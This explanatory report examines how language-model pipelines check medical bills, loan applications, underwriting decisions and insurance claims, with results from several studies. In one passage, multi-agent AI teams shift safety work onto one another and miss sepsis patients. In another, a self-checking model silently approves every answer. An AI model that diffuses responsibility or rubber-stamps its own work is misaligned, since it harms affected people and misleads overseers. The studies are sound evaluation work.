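5. Software takes the most severe finding as the outcome for the whole bill. A contradiction or broken rule is the most severe and means "not supported". Next comes "not evaluable", for an incomplete verdict or an unknown code, and then "insufficient documentation". The system approves a bill only if nothing on it has any of these findings.

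One of the test bills is dated 19 March 2024. The software finds the 2024 catalogue, in which all three billed codes exist. Each quantity is within its limit, and none of the codes excludes another, so the bill passes every coded rule. The model then has to judge three items:

| Billed item | What the notes record | Correct verdict | Suitable evidence span (translated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examination prompted by a symptom | The doctor examined the right knee because it hurt | Supported | "examination of the right knee" |
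| Consultation by phone or video | The consultation took place at the practice | Contradicted | "there was no telephone contact" |
| Ultrasound of one organ | An ultrasound, with no organ named | Information missing | None required |

The contradiction outweighs the missing detail, so the outcome is "not supported". If the model had detected the contradiction but quoted nothing, the outcome would have been "not evaluable". The system would still not have approved the bill, but the reviewer would have received a vaguer reason.

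In other test bills, software catches errors that a person checking line by line could easily miss. Three blood samples exceed the limit of two in November 2024 but not in October 2025, because the newer catalogue raises the limit to three. Another bill lists one wound dressing on one line and two on the next, for a total of three, but the catalogue allows only two.

A different bill charges for two blood samples, which is within the limit, but the notes record one. Only the model can catch this. The two samples are billed on separate lines, so the software gives the model the total billed under the code. Without that total, the model could match the one documented sample to each line in turn.

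The same question could expose the invented follow-up visit on Bregman's invoice. If the clinic's notes don't mention the visit, the correct verdict is "information missing". The reviewer would still have to ask the clinic, because a doctor can forget to record a real visit.

### What changed compared with a single model call

Hölter and colleagues tested the system on 36 synthetic bills, using a 14-code catalogue modelled on the German fee schedule. Claude Fable 5 drafted the bills and two of the researchers revised them. Nine bills should have been approved and 27 should not. Four open models, small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers, each processed every bill once.

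For comparison, each model also judged every bill in a single call. It received the notes, the bill, both versions of the catalogue and instructions for applying them, and made every decision itself. A third arrangement used the full system without the lists of required details. A false acceptance is a bill that was approved but should not have been.

| Model | Correct, single call | Correct, full system | Correct, without the lists | False acceptances, single call | False acceptances, full system | False acceptances, without the lists |
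|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| medgemma:27b | 19 | 22 | 20 | 14 | 5 | 10 |
| gemma4:31b | 35 | 28 | 31 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| qwen3:14b | 32 | 33 | 31 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| qwen3:4b | 32 | 28 | 32 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The full system helped Medgemma most, reducing the number of bad bills it approved from 14 of 27 in a single call to five. About half of this improvement depended on the lists of required details. Without them, it approved ten. But its other errors rose from three to nine, so its correct outcomes increased only from 19 to 22.

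Gemma4 did better alone, getting 35 of the 36 bills right in a single call and 28 in the full system. Its eight errors in the full system were all good bills held back or bad bills stopped for the wrong reason, so none was a false acceptance. Across all four models, the full system made more errors than single calls (33 against 26) but fewer false acceptances (6 against 16). Nearly all of the drop in false acceptances came from medgemma. The full system might help a payer with a weak model, but with a model like gemma4 it would mostly create more work for reviewers.

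The coded rules could help only a little in this test. Six of the 36 bills come out right whatever the model answers, five because they break a limit or an exclusion and one because it predates the first catalogue. Two more contain unknown codes, so the system can't approve them. The other 28 outcomes depend on the model's reading. The rules were also easy for a model to apply, because both catalogue versions together have only 28 entries and fit in one prompt. A real fee schedule is far longer, and Hölter and colleagues leave open how well a single model call would work with one.

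Deriving the outcome in software did prevent one kind of mistake. A bill contained the code I1, which doesn't exist, probably in place of I01. In a single call, qwen3:14b flagged that the catalogue had no rule for I1 but approved the bill anyway. The full system also flagged the missing rule, but it abstained because its software can't approve a bill with an unknown code.

### Correct verdicts without a quotation

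The search for quotations explains part of gemma4's decline. Across the four models and both arrangements that used it, the search changed 21 verdicts to "incomplete", and 19 of those had been correct.

In one case, the bill charged for an examination that, according to an explicit statement in the notes, the doctor had not carried out. Gemma4 correctly answered "contradicted" but quoted nothing, so the system returned "not evaluable" instead of "not supported". Without the list of required details, Gemma4 gave the same verdict and quoted the right sentence. The answer format may have contributed, because the model had to fill in its quotations first, then any missing details, and its verdict last. In this case it listed missing details, which the instructions forbid for a contradiction. It may have started with an "information missing" answer, which needs no quotation, and switched to "contradicted"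 when it reached the verdict.

The lists of required details also caused problems. For a wound dressing, the catalogue requires the type of wound and adds "small, superficial, uncomplicated" in brackets. Hölter and colleagues acknowledge that this wording can be read in different ways. The correct verdict on a dressing is "supported" in 11 of the bills, but none of their notes contains all three words. A model that requires all three would hold back four of the nine good bills. As with the missile specification and the paid-work clause, the remedy is to write down which reading applies.

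Removing the lists would be a mistake, because they helped every model find gaps in the notes. Fourteen items lacked a required detail, so the four models had 56 chances in total to detect a gap. They detected 44 with the lists and 29 without, and Medgemma detected none without them.

When the model omits a quotation, the system would probably do better to ask for it once more before abstaining. It already repeats requests that time out or return malformed answers. It also stores the model's original verdict beside the changed one, so a reviewer can see that the model found a contradiction but did not quote it.

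Abstention here protects the payer more than the patient. A single crash or missing quotation blocks approval of the whole bill. Either can also stop a rejection, as the missing quotation did in gemma4's case, but not if another item breaks a rule or has a quoted contradiction. If the model misreads the notes, answers "contradicted" and quotes any passage that exists in them, the outcome is "not supported". An insurer using this design should therefore treat a rejection as a proposal for the reviewer to decide on.

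### A real quotation can fail to support the finding

The quotation check is also easy to pass. Hölter and colleagues point out that a single letter or digit is enough if it occurs in the notes. A longer quotation can be genuine without supporting the model's conclusion. Suppose a model concludes that Bregman was doing paid work and quotes "carrying boxes for a friend's removal firm" from her claim form. The software finds the words in the form and keeps the conclusion, although the quotation doesn't mention payment.

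In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. Fourteen models answered 222 synthetic questions about heart disease and diabetes from four medical guidelines, and had to attach a verbatim quotation to every claim. Software checked that the quotations were real. Another model then received only the question, the claim and its quotations, and judged whether the quotations supported every part of the claim.

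Claude Opus 5 attached a real quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1%. GPT-5-mini had the highest rate of full support, at 78.3%. Most claims that fell short were partly supported. In one answer, Claude recommended low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy, and its quotation supported the aspirin and the dose but not the week.

Most of these claims probably matched the guidelines. When Zhang and colleagues had a model search for the missing evidence in the sections Claude had read, the share of fully supported claims rose to 85.1%, so the usual fault was a quotation that was too short. That is less serious than an invented fact, but a reviewer who reads only the quotation can't tell the two apart.

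An inexact quotation doesn't prove that a finding is wrong either. *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* (2026), which ran the same kind of search on aviation safety reports, notes that a passage can fail this search and still keep the source's meaning. Zhang and colleagues accepted quotations that differed from the source only in capital letters, symbols or formatting. For Claude Haiku 4.5, 45% of quotations matched exactly, and another 24% matched once the software ignored those differences. A pipeline that requires an exact match would reject that 24%.

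The model that judged support could also serve as a checker in a claims pipeline. On a sample of 70 cases, it agreed with each of two human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other, though both annotators had also co-written the paper. The question is narrow and the input is short. A checker given only "Bregman was doing paid work" and the words about carrying boxes should flag that those words don't mention payment.

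### A loan checker at Erste Bank

In the billing system, people wrote the catalogue and software applied its limits. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (Voboril, 2026) describes a prototype in which a model did both jobs. Voboril built it during an internship at Erste Bank in Austria to check company loan applications against the bank's lending policy. The policy has 90 numbered paragraphs and refers to 38 other documents, which the prototype did not cover. An annex lists 16 policy exceptions, deviations that the bank may permit but staff must flag in the application.

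In the first stage, Claude Opus 4.8 reads the policy one paragraph at a time. It keeps a paragraph only if the paragraph contains a concrete requirement for the content of an application and at least one sample application contains the relevant kind of information. It then saves the requirement as a structured record with a description, conditions and exceptions. In the second stage, the same model checks one application against one rule at a time. It marks the application as compliant, non-compliant, a policy exception, missing information or in need of manual review, and gives its reasons.

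These records are rules in a fixed format, but software doesn't execute them, so they aren't coded rules. If a requirement applies only above a certain turnover, the model finds the turnover and makes the comparison. Saving the rules still lets an expert read and correct them once, and the bank can reuse them until the policy changes.

Voboril ran the extraction five times. Each run produced 34 to 36 rules, and 33 of the 37 distinct rules appeared in all five, including all 16 that an expert had marked as critical. This suggests that random omissions are rare, but a model can also misread a paragraph the same way every time, as *Too Consistent to Detect* found for other tasks. The sample applications could also cause an omission. If all of them neglect a requirement, the model may treat it as information that applications don't contain and discard the paragraph, leaving the rule set without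 the requirement that staff most often forget.

The final set contained the 36 rules that appeared in at least three runs. Voboril applied them to 11 real applications, which made 396 checks:

| Verdict | Checks |
|---|---|
| Compliant | 290 |
| Policy exception | 41 |
| Non-compliant | 38 |
| Missing information | 25 |
| Manual review required | 2 |

The applications contained 13 known policy exceptions, and the checker marked 11 of them. With so few cases, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 96%. The test may also have been easier than it looks, because the checker can simply repeat any exception that the application names. Staff are supposed to name exceptions in the application, and at least one application did.

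That application produced one of the two misses. As with the code I1, the model got the details right but the conclusion wrong. It correctly identified that the exception applied and that the application already mentioned it, but it marked the rule as compliant. A single label had to cover both whether the exception applied and whether staff had disclosed it. The billing system's remedy would work here too, with the model answering the two questions separately and software deriving the label.

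In the other miss, the new loan had no covenants, but the end of the application listed covenants from an earlier loan. The model couldn't determine which loan they belonged to and raised no flag, although it could have referred the application for manual review. Searching for quotations would not have helped, because the old covenants were in the document. It would be better to prompt the model for the covenant and the loan it belongs to, with a quotation for each.

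The checker also found problems that staff had overlooked, including missing collateral. In another loan application, it determined from the company's turnover that a short environmental and social risk form was required, and correctly reported that it was missing. It also flagged a missing industry analysis, which was absent from the documents it received but may have been in others it hadn't received. Most of the "missing information" verdicts arose in a similar way, because the rules referred to documents that the checker couldn't open.

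Nobody counted all the false alarms. Voboril and an expert examined selected findings and confirmed that some flags were wrong and that the checker tended to flag too much. It gave 106 verdicts other than "compliant", nearly ten per application, though some concern the same problem because several rules cover related topics. It also made 41 marks for policy exceptions. Setting aside one mark for each of the 11 known exceptions it found leaves 30, which are some mixture of repeats, new discoveries and false alarms. Without the proportions, the bank can't tell whether the checker saves time. Its staff could find out by classifying every flag on a few dozen applications.

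### When a model writes the checking code

A bank could go further and turn the extracted rules into programs. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) argue for this in *Confidently Wrong*, but they write for Aethis, a company that makes software for running such rules, so their comparison needs some caution. They tested models on requirements with nested exceptions, of the form "required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly answered 61 of 68 questions about an invented certification law and failed the other seven on all ten attempts. A month later, most of those failures had disappeared, although the model's name had not changed.

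The change was an improvement, but a bank that had tested its checker in March would have been using a different one in April without knowing it. Coded rules don't change in this way, but they consistently repeat any mistake they contain. The perfect scores that Simpson and colleagues report for their engine show that it followed its rules as written, but if a rule had the wrong deductible, the engine would apply it to every claim.

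*VerifierBench*, which supplied the earlier example of a program that couldn't read a bare user ID, tested how well 19 models write checking code for 222 software tasks. Given a task, each model wrote a program to judge whether a solution was valid. The researchers ran these programs on 4,993 solutions with known answers. Depending on the model, the programs rejected 79% to 96% of the invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of the valid ones. The highest-ranked model, GPT-6 Astra, rejected 95% of the invalid solutions and accepted 67% of the valid ones.

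Both kinds of error appeared on a task that required changing the location in a user's profile while keeping the name and email address. GPT-5.6 Sol's program was written for a different profile format and rejected all six valid solutions. Claude Opus 4.8's program accepted all six, but it didn't properly check whether the name and email address had stayed the same and accepted 12 of 18 invalid solutions. Kimi K3's program accepted all six valid solutions and two invalid ones.

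A rule that rejects everything would produce many flags in an insurer's pipeline on its first day, but a missing test would produce none, and nobody would notice it until someone found a wrong payment. In the records of nine models that the researchers analysed, programs that reject everything caused 88% to 96% of all rejections of valid solutions.

Narrower mistakes are also hard to notice. One program had to recognise three office items in an order. Its word list included "keyboard" and "chair" but not "headphones", so it counted two items and rejected every valid solution. A rule for Bregman's policy might similarly list the treatments for a broken wrist but omit follow-up visits. Another program accepted currencies only as international codes, so in a claim file it would accept "EUR 760" and reject "€760".

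The models tested their programs, but often on the wrong examples. The researchers examined 16 programs with unjustified conditions, chosen because they had failed. In half of them, the model had tried only solutions that already met the condition, and in the rest, the program had never accepted a complete valid solution during testing. The tests relied on the same mistaken assumption as the programs, much as two checkers can misread something in the same way.

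These tasks came from programming and software tools, not insurance or lending, and the results varied greatly by type. Programs that compared the values in a request with the instructions accepted 79% of valid solutions on average, while those that had to examine the resulting state of a system accepted 28%. Checking the fields of a bill is more like comparing values in a request. An insurer can also test a new rule on old files that experts have approved, which the models could not do. The insurer should include files that differ in ways the policy permits, such as using another currency format, and, for each requirement, a file that breaks only that one, because there is no other way to find a missing check.

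### What coded rules can and cannot test

Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme mainly for older people, uses coded rules to check more than a billion claims a year. *Medicare payment operations and their role in identifying improper payments* (2026), a chapter in a report by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, describes these checks. Software first tests whether each claim is complete and whether it duplicates another. It then applies over 4.5 million coded edits to claims for outpatient services, practitioners' services and medical equipment. These edits stop, for example, a claim for trimming 13 toenails or a heart rhythm strip billed alongside the full electrocardiogram that includes it.

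Even a simple duplicate check needs exceptions. Two claims for the same procedure on the same patient and day may both be correct if the doctor treated the right side and then the left. The billing format has a code for each side, so the software can distinguish these claims from duplicates. Where the format has no field for the difference, a rule either flags both valid claims and duplicates or passes both.

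Coded rules are strong on form, limits, sums and conflicts between entries. Each kind still lets through a related error in which the entries are consistent but untrue:

| Kind of rule | Error it catches | Related error that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Code I1, which isn't in the catalogue | A valid code for an injection into a muscle, when the doctor injected into a vein |
| Limit | Three wound dressings where two are allowed | Two blood samples billed and one taken |
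| Sum | Invoice lines that don't add up to the total | An invented €90 visit that is included in the total |
| Conflict | A short and a detailed consultation on the same bill | A telephone consultation billed for a visit in person |

Software can also apply a payout formula, but only once it has the right facts.

Medicare's own audits estimate that 6.6% of payments in its traditional programme, or $28.8 billion, were improper in the 2025 fiscal year, despite the edits. The estimate comes from a separate review of about 37,500 randomly chosen claims. Insufficient or missing documentation accounted for 68% of the improper amount. Many of those patients may well have received the treatment, but the records didn't establish it. The edits couldn't detect this because they check the codes, dates and quantities in the claim, and Medicare's contractors look at further documents for only a small number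 of claims before they pay.

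## An insurance underwriting agent and its critic

An underwriter decides whether an insurer should take on a customer and on what terms, largely by reading reports and judging risk. In February 2026, researchers published a test of a prototype for commercial property and casualty insurance. The prototype uses a language model, here called the *agent*, to read the reports and write a draft, and a *critic*, which is used only to challenge that draft.

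### One model in two roles

1. The agent reads the application, looks up the insurer's guidelines and drafts a recommendation with reasons.
2. The critic's instructions tell it to challenge the recommendation and verify every fact. It returns a list of objections.
3. The agent revises its draft once.
4. Software checks the format of the result.
5. A human underwriter decides. The system can't accept or decline a customer itself.

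Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays both roles, so the test shows what a change of role can do, not a change of model.

In one case, an apartment building from 1970 had few past losses, and the agent recommended insuring it at a discount. The critic cited the guideline on old electrical systems and pointed out that an inspection report described the original wiring. The agent then made the discount conditional on new wiring within a year. In another case, a restaurant's application said that it served no alcohol, but the attached menu listed cocktails. The critic caught this contradiction, which the agent had missed.

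Neither the agent nor the critic noticed that an insured property had a daycare centre, which should have triggered a special rule. The critic can find a fact that the agent overlooked, but because the same model plays both roles, the critic is more likely to miss a fact whose importance the model doesn't recognise.

### Results on 500 cases

| | Agent alone | Agent and critic |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions, all 500 cases | 92% | 96% |
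| 100 simple cases | 98% | 99% |
| 250 medium cases | 93% | 97% |
| 150 complex cases | 85% | 93% |
| Risky cases wrongly accepted | 18 | 5 |
| Outputs with unsupported statements | 11.3% | 3.8% |
| Median processing time | 15 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Model cost per case | $0.29 | $0.55 |

Across the 500 cases, the critic cut wrong decisions from about 40 to 20. About half of the wrong decisions it prevented were in the complex cases. The extra model calls cost $130 in total, or $6.50 for each wrong decision avoided, which is far less than the cost of one bad commercial policy.

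The unsupported statements included an alarm system that the application didn't mention and guidelines that didn't exist. The researchers classed every unsupported statement that remained after the critic's review as minor. They found no major ones in 500 cases, but the true rate of major ones could still be as high as about 0.6%.

In a separate test of 30 files with deliberate contradictions, the agent alone detected 13, and the agent and critic together detected 27. On 20 cases from unfamiliar lines of insurance, the agent alone deferred to a person four times, and with the critic it did so every time. A critic that objected to everything would also get a perfect score on the second test, so judging the critic also requires counting its false alarms.

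### Objections that helped and revisions that hurt

The critic caught 87% of the problems, and about one flag in eight was a false alarm. In Song's test, Claude caught only about a quarter of the planted errors in a new session, but it had no source documents.

The critic flagged 225 cases, or 45%. If the catch rate and false alarms also count cases, about 198 of those flags were justified and 27 were not, and the critic missed problems in about 30 of the 275 unflagged cases. An underwriter who skims the unflagged cases would therefore overlook a problem in about one of every nine.

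Far more drafts had a problem than had a wrong decision, so most of the critic's work must have concerned reasons, conditions or supporting details. That work may be useful to the underwriter, but the accuracy figures don't measure it.

Decisions improved less than the critic's scores suggest. The researchers report that revision fixed 91% of the problems the critic flagged. If the critic had caught 87% of the 40 wrong decisions and revision had fixed 91% of those, about 32 would have been corrected and eight left wrong. Instead, about 20 decisions were wrong after revision. Either the critic is worse at catching wrong decisions than other problems, or revision turned about a dozen right decisions into wrong ones.

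The reported p-value suggests that revision made some decisions worse. The researchers give a p-value of 0.003 for the gain in accuracy and cite McNemar's test, which compares the number of cases that improved with the number that got worse. If they used that test here, 31 decisions improving and 11 getting worse would produce the net gain of 20 and roughly this p-value. The pipeline should therefore keep the original recommendation and show the underwriter every case in which the revision changed the decision. On these figures, that would be about 42 of 500 cases.

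### Do the error types add up?

After the critic's review, five of the 20 wrong decisions were risky cases that the system wrongly accepted. The other 15 are 3% of all cases, which matches the rate the researchers give for unnecessary refusals and restrictions. They also report that the system missed a subtle risk or guideline condition in about 2% of cases. These two rates add up to 5%, but the overall error rate is 4%. Rounding could explain the difference, or some of the missed conditions may not have changed the decision.

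With the critic, wrong acceptances fell from 18 to five, or 72%, while other wrong decisions, by the same subtraction, fell from about 22 to 15, or about a third. A critic that looks for reasons to object probably makes the agent more cautious, which prevents wrong acceptances even when the agent's judgment is no better. But caution alone can't explain the result, because it would have increased unnecessary refusals.

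The 11.3% figure for unsupported statements has a smaller problem. The researchers describe it as a share of cases, but 11.3% of 500 cases is 56.5, which isn't a whole number. The figure may be an average of two people's counts.

Human accuracy is 100% by definition, because the underwriters' decisions serve as the right answers. The researchers also give a human benchmark of 98% on complex cases, which can't be true if the overall figure is 100%. Neither number measures how often underwriters are wrong or disagree.

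Underwriters can disagree a great deal. *How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, describes an audit in which an insurer's underwriters priced identical policies, and the median difference between their prices was 55%. Underwriters may disagree less about whether to accept a customer than about what price to set, but some of the system's 20 "errors" could be decisions that another underwriter would have made. The prototype's test would have been more informative if two underwriters had judged each case separately.

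### The critic or the second attempt?

Only the agent with a critic gets a second attempt at each case. The test doesn't include an agent that rereads and revises its own draft without a critic, so it can't separate the value of the criticism from the value of another try.

Yang, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines*, made this comparison with small open models. One model wrote an answer, and a second revised it with or without a critique from a third. On planning, summaries, logic puzzles and program optimisation, a critique from even the smallest model raised scores by 4.6 to 11.1 percentage points. The critic's size mattered much less than the reviser's. In meeting planning, changing the critic's size moved the score by at most 9 points, while changing the reviser's size moved it by 32. A weak reviser could make the answer worse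 than the first draft.

This favours the critic, but the critique also takes extra computation. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compared methods while holding the amount of generated text equal. On mathematics problems, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 3.6 to 10.1 points lower when it repeatedly revised its answer than when it solved the problem several times and took the most common result.

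Repeated attempts might help with underwriting too, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 doesn't always give the same answer. Dsouza, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarking Agents in Insurance Underwriting Environments* that its success rate fell by roughly 20% when it had to get a task right on all four tries. An insurer could run the agent two or three times and send cases with different decisions to an underwriter, but this would miss errors the agent makes every time. Written reasons are also hard to combine by vote.

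The critic's instructions may also explain part of the gain. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested reviewing systems on scientific papers with planted errors. With the same model and tools, replacing a one-sentence prompt with a longer, structured one raised the share of errors found by over 30 percentage points, partly because the model then used its tools much more. Perhaps the underwriting agent would have made fewer mistakes if its first prompt had included an instruction to verify every fact.

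A better test would therefore compare four arrangements on the same cases and report the cost of each: the agent with the critic's instructions in its first prompt, the agent with a plain second pass, several independent drafts, and the agent with a critic.

Mirzaei found another problem that insurers should watch for. One method had a model check its own answer and try again only if the check failed. The smallest model approved every answer, so the method never tried again, and nothing in its output showed this. The underwriting critic did flag drafts, but if its flag rate dropped from 45% to 5% after a software update, the insurer should find out whether the drafts had improved or the critic had stopped working.

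### Cases made from conversations

The cases came from a dataset by Snorkel AI, a company that builds data for training and testing models. Dsouza and colleagues at the company describe the dataset, in which fictional businesses apply to a fictional insurer. In each conversation, a simulated underwriter asks an AI assistant for help and gives it at most two facts about the applicant at a time. The assistant has to ask for what it needs and look up the rest in guidelines and databases.

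The six kinds of question are which industry code fits the business, whether it counts as small, whether it passes an initial screening, which other insurance to offer, what limits to set, and what deductibles to set. None calls for a final decision to accept or decline the customer. The screening question comes closest, but it only covers whether the insurer considers that kind of business.

The listed facts about each applicant include its revenue, payroll, location and a basic description of its property, but no inspection reports or menus. The researchers who tested the critic presumably added such documents and the final decisions. The critic's accuracy therefore depends heavily on these additions, which Snorkel's own checks don't cover. According to Snorkel AI's *SnorkelUnderwrite*, Snorkel's experts confirmed that the original tasks were realistic, and software generated the reference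 answers.

Dsouza and colleagues also found that some models recommended products that many insurers sell but this one didn't. On questions about which products to offer, the smaller GPT-5 models did so 58% to 66% of the time. These unsupported recommendations are easy to miss because they would seem plausible to a critic working from general knowledge. To catch them, the critic has to compare each product with the insurer's list, which ordinary software could also do.

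Counting unsupported statements is difficult too. When Dsouza and colleagues asked models to look for them in general, the models found most of them but also mislabeled many reasoning errors as unsupported statements. The company therefore counted only products missing from the guidelines. The underwriting test's drop from 11.3% to 3.8% covers a much broader category, so it depends more on what the people counting considered unsupported.

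The researchers who tested the critic acknowledge that real applications are messier than their curated cases, and they treat their results as an upper bound on what an insurer would see.

### Why a named checker may work better than a team

Adding agents doesn't automatically add checking. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* that teams could behave less ethically than one agent. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) followed up in *Aligning AI Teams*, comparing single agents with teams of nine running the same Claude model.

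In the main task, the agents wrote a program to select which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, but the budget covered treatment for only 14, so the agents, who knew both goals, had to choose between them.

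The single agent wrote the whole program, while the team had a manager who divided it into eight parts and gave one to each of eight coders. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's programs caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis patients than the single agent's did. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 1 with Sonnet 4.6 and 5 with Opus 4.1.

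Srinivasan and colleagues then tried to close the gap. They assigned a reviewer to each coder, had the coders review each other, or had the manager review everything. None of these worked reliably, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every coder they were personally responsible for safety didn't work reliably either.

Naming one coder as safety lead worked better. The lead was responsible for the safety of the finished program and could change any part of it. The team did best when the manager also wrote a document setting out the safety requirements. The table shows the gain over the ordinary team, averaged across the five models. The second task was a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation and still attract readers.

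| Arrangement | Sepsis patients caught | Recommendations free of misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | +24.1 points | +12.4 points |
| Team with group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| Team with safety document | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Team with safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Team with both document and lead | +31.8 | +8.5 |

Judging by the logs, the ordinary teams seem to have done badly on sepsis because their agents tested the complete program less often and were less likely to fix it when they found that it missed patients. Some treated the problem as another agent's job. Srinivasan and colleagues call this *diffusion of responsibility*, a term from research on bystanders in emergencies. When they adjusted for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it, the single agent's lead shrank from 24.1 points to 3.9.

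That adjustment doesn't prove the cause, because the researchers observed these behaviours rather than assigning them. On the news task, it reduced the gap only from 12.4 points to 10.4, and a safety lead without the document made almost no difference. The teams also faced a conflict between safety and cost, whereas the underwriting critic mostly checks facts and guidelines.

Still, the critic has two advantages over the reviewers in those teams: it sees the complete recommendation, and its only job is to find problems. But unlike the safety lead, it can't correct anything itself. In the underwriting study, 78% of its flags led to a revision, although about 88% were justified, so at least one flag in ten was justified but changed nothing. The pipeline should pass such objections to the underwriter and not let the agent dismiss them.

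A claims pipeline can also divide the work so finely that nothing checks the whole claim. If one model checks the text recognition in Ana Bregman's file, another the extracted fields and a third the payment, all three may check their parts correctly and still not detect that the doctor's note is missing. The insurer should give one checker the complete file, ask whether the documents justify paying €610, and require it to list any documents it still needs.

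## A benchmark of 3,780 insurance claims

The underwriting test measured how often the agent decided wrongly, but it didn't locate the step at which each decision failed. Zhang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *InsClaimBench*, scored six models at every step of a claim. Their benchmark appeared in October 2026 and contains 3,780 synthetic files for car, property and health insurance, modelled on real claim materials. Each file comes with about 23 yes-or-no rules, such as whether the event fell within the insured period. The rules combine into three modules:

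- Eligibility: the policy is valid and in force for this claimant and event.
- Cause: a covered event happened and led to the claimed loss.
- Coverage: the loss is of a kind the policy pays for, and no exclusion blocks it.

If a claim passes all three, the insurer pays, and the last step is to calculate the amount.

The files form 375 families, each with a base claim and about nine variants. The researchers changed some of the facts in each variant, so they know which answers should change and which should stay the same. Jin Liu and colleagues presented an earlier benchmark for complex claims, InsLogicBench, at the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. It is based instead on argumentation logic, a formal way of representing how arguments support or defeat each other.

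### From rules to payment

Claims experts defined how the rules combine, and software applies their formulas to produce the correct answers. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a medical policy that has ten basic rules and four more for each exclusion. In their example, the claimant submits a bill for 24,000 yuan.

1. Eligibility: the policy is in force, the event falls within the insured period, and the claimant didn't withhold anything that would bar cover. The claim passes.
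2. Cause: a covered medical event occurred, and the treatment was related and necessary. The event fell within the waiting period, an initial period without cover, but an exception for accidents applies. The claim passes.
3. Coverage: the hospital and the expenses qualify, and no law bars payment. One exclusion needs checking. It blocks payment only if its factual condition is present, that condition is connected to the loss, the exclusion is legally effective, and no exception restores cover. The first three are true here, but an exception restores cover. The claim passes.
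4. Decision: all three modules pass, so the insurer pays.
5. Amount: 2,000 yuan of the bill is outside the policy's scope and another source has already compensated 10,000, which leaves 12,000. The policy pays half of the first 10,000 and all of the rest, so the benefit is 5,000 + 2,000 = 7,000 yuan.

If only 6,500 yuan remained under the policy limit, the benefit would be 6,500. If the insurer had already advanced 1,000 of the 7,000, it would now transfer 6,000.

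The example contains 14 yes-or-no judgments. A single error in any of nine of them would turn the payment into a refusal, while a single error in any of the other five would not affect the outcome. For example, a model that overlooks the accident exception refuses the claim, but one that overlooks the whole exclusion still pays the right amount, because the exception would have restored cover anyway.

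### Decisions and amounts

| Model | Decision right, all claims | Decision right, car | Decision right, medical | Decision and amount right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.1% | 82.6% | 73.5% | 69.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 79.3% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 73.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.5% | 79.8% | 71.8% | 69.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 76.6% | 80.8% | 71.8% | 64.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.2% | 86.8% | 69.9% | 64.3% |
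| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.2% | 80.4% | 65.1% | 47.5% |

Every model did worst on claims for medical expenses. Kimi K2.6 made the most correct decisions, but when the amount also had to be correct, it ranked fifth and Gemini 3.8 Flash ranked first.

Four claims experts judged a sample of about a tenth of the families and got about 97% of the decisions right. The experts had the text of the rules, but the models made their payout decisions without it. This probably explains some of the gap of 17 to 23 percentage points between the experts and the models.

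### How small error rates add up

Zhang and colleagues also asked the models to judge each rule. GPT-5.6 Sol was right on 95.5% of the rules, but it got every rule right in only 36.9% of the files. Most of the drop comes from the number of rules per file. The benchmark has 86,656 rule judgments for 3,780 files, or about 23 per file. If each judgment is right with probability 0.955 and errors are independent, all 23 are right with probability 0.955²³, or about 0.35.

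| Model | Single rules right | All rules right, if errors were independent | All rules right, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 35% | 36.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.6% | 28% | 32.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 91.9% | 14% | 26.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91.5% | 13% | 15.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 89.3% | 7% | 14.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 87.1% | 4% | 26.5% |

The formula works well for GPT-5.6 Sol and badly for DeepSeek, whose errors cluster in some of the files. DeepSeek gets about three rules wrong per file on average, but more than a quarter of its files have no errors, and the rest have about four each. A company that sends doubtful files to a person would have fewer files to review than if the same errors were spread evenly.

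*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats this formula as a baseline. At 99% per step, the chance of a flawless run drops below one half at 69 steps, but dependence between errors can raise or lower that chance, and a run can still succeed if something repairs the error. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) found a large deviation from the formula on long sequences of software tasks. GPT-5.5 completed 94.9% of single segments, which predicts a 35% pass rate for 20 in a row, but it passed 72.7%. Part of the difference comes from the grading, which counted only the final result and the earlier steps it depended on. That is closer to scoring a claim by its payout decision, where GPT-5.6 Sol reached 80%, than to requiring every rule to be right.

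How well people would do on the same measure is unclear. The experts reportedly got 94.0% of single rules right and every rule right in 92.5% of files. For both figures to be true, the files with errors would need to average about 18 wrong answers out of 23, which isn't believable for a claims expert. Each pair of experts who judged the same files agreed on about 91% of their yes-or-no answers, so flawless files were probably much rarer than 92.5%.

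### Right decisions with wrong reasons

In 48% to 67% of the files, depending on the model, the decision was right but at least one rule judgment was wrong. Such files accounted for 60% of GPT-5.6 Sol's correct decisions and 84% of Kimi K2.6's.

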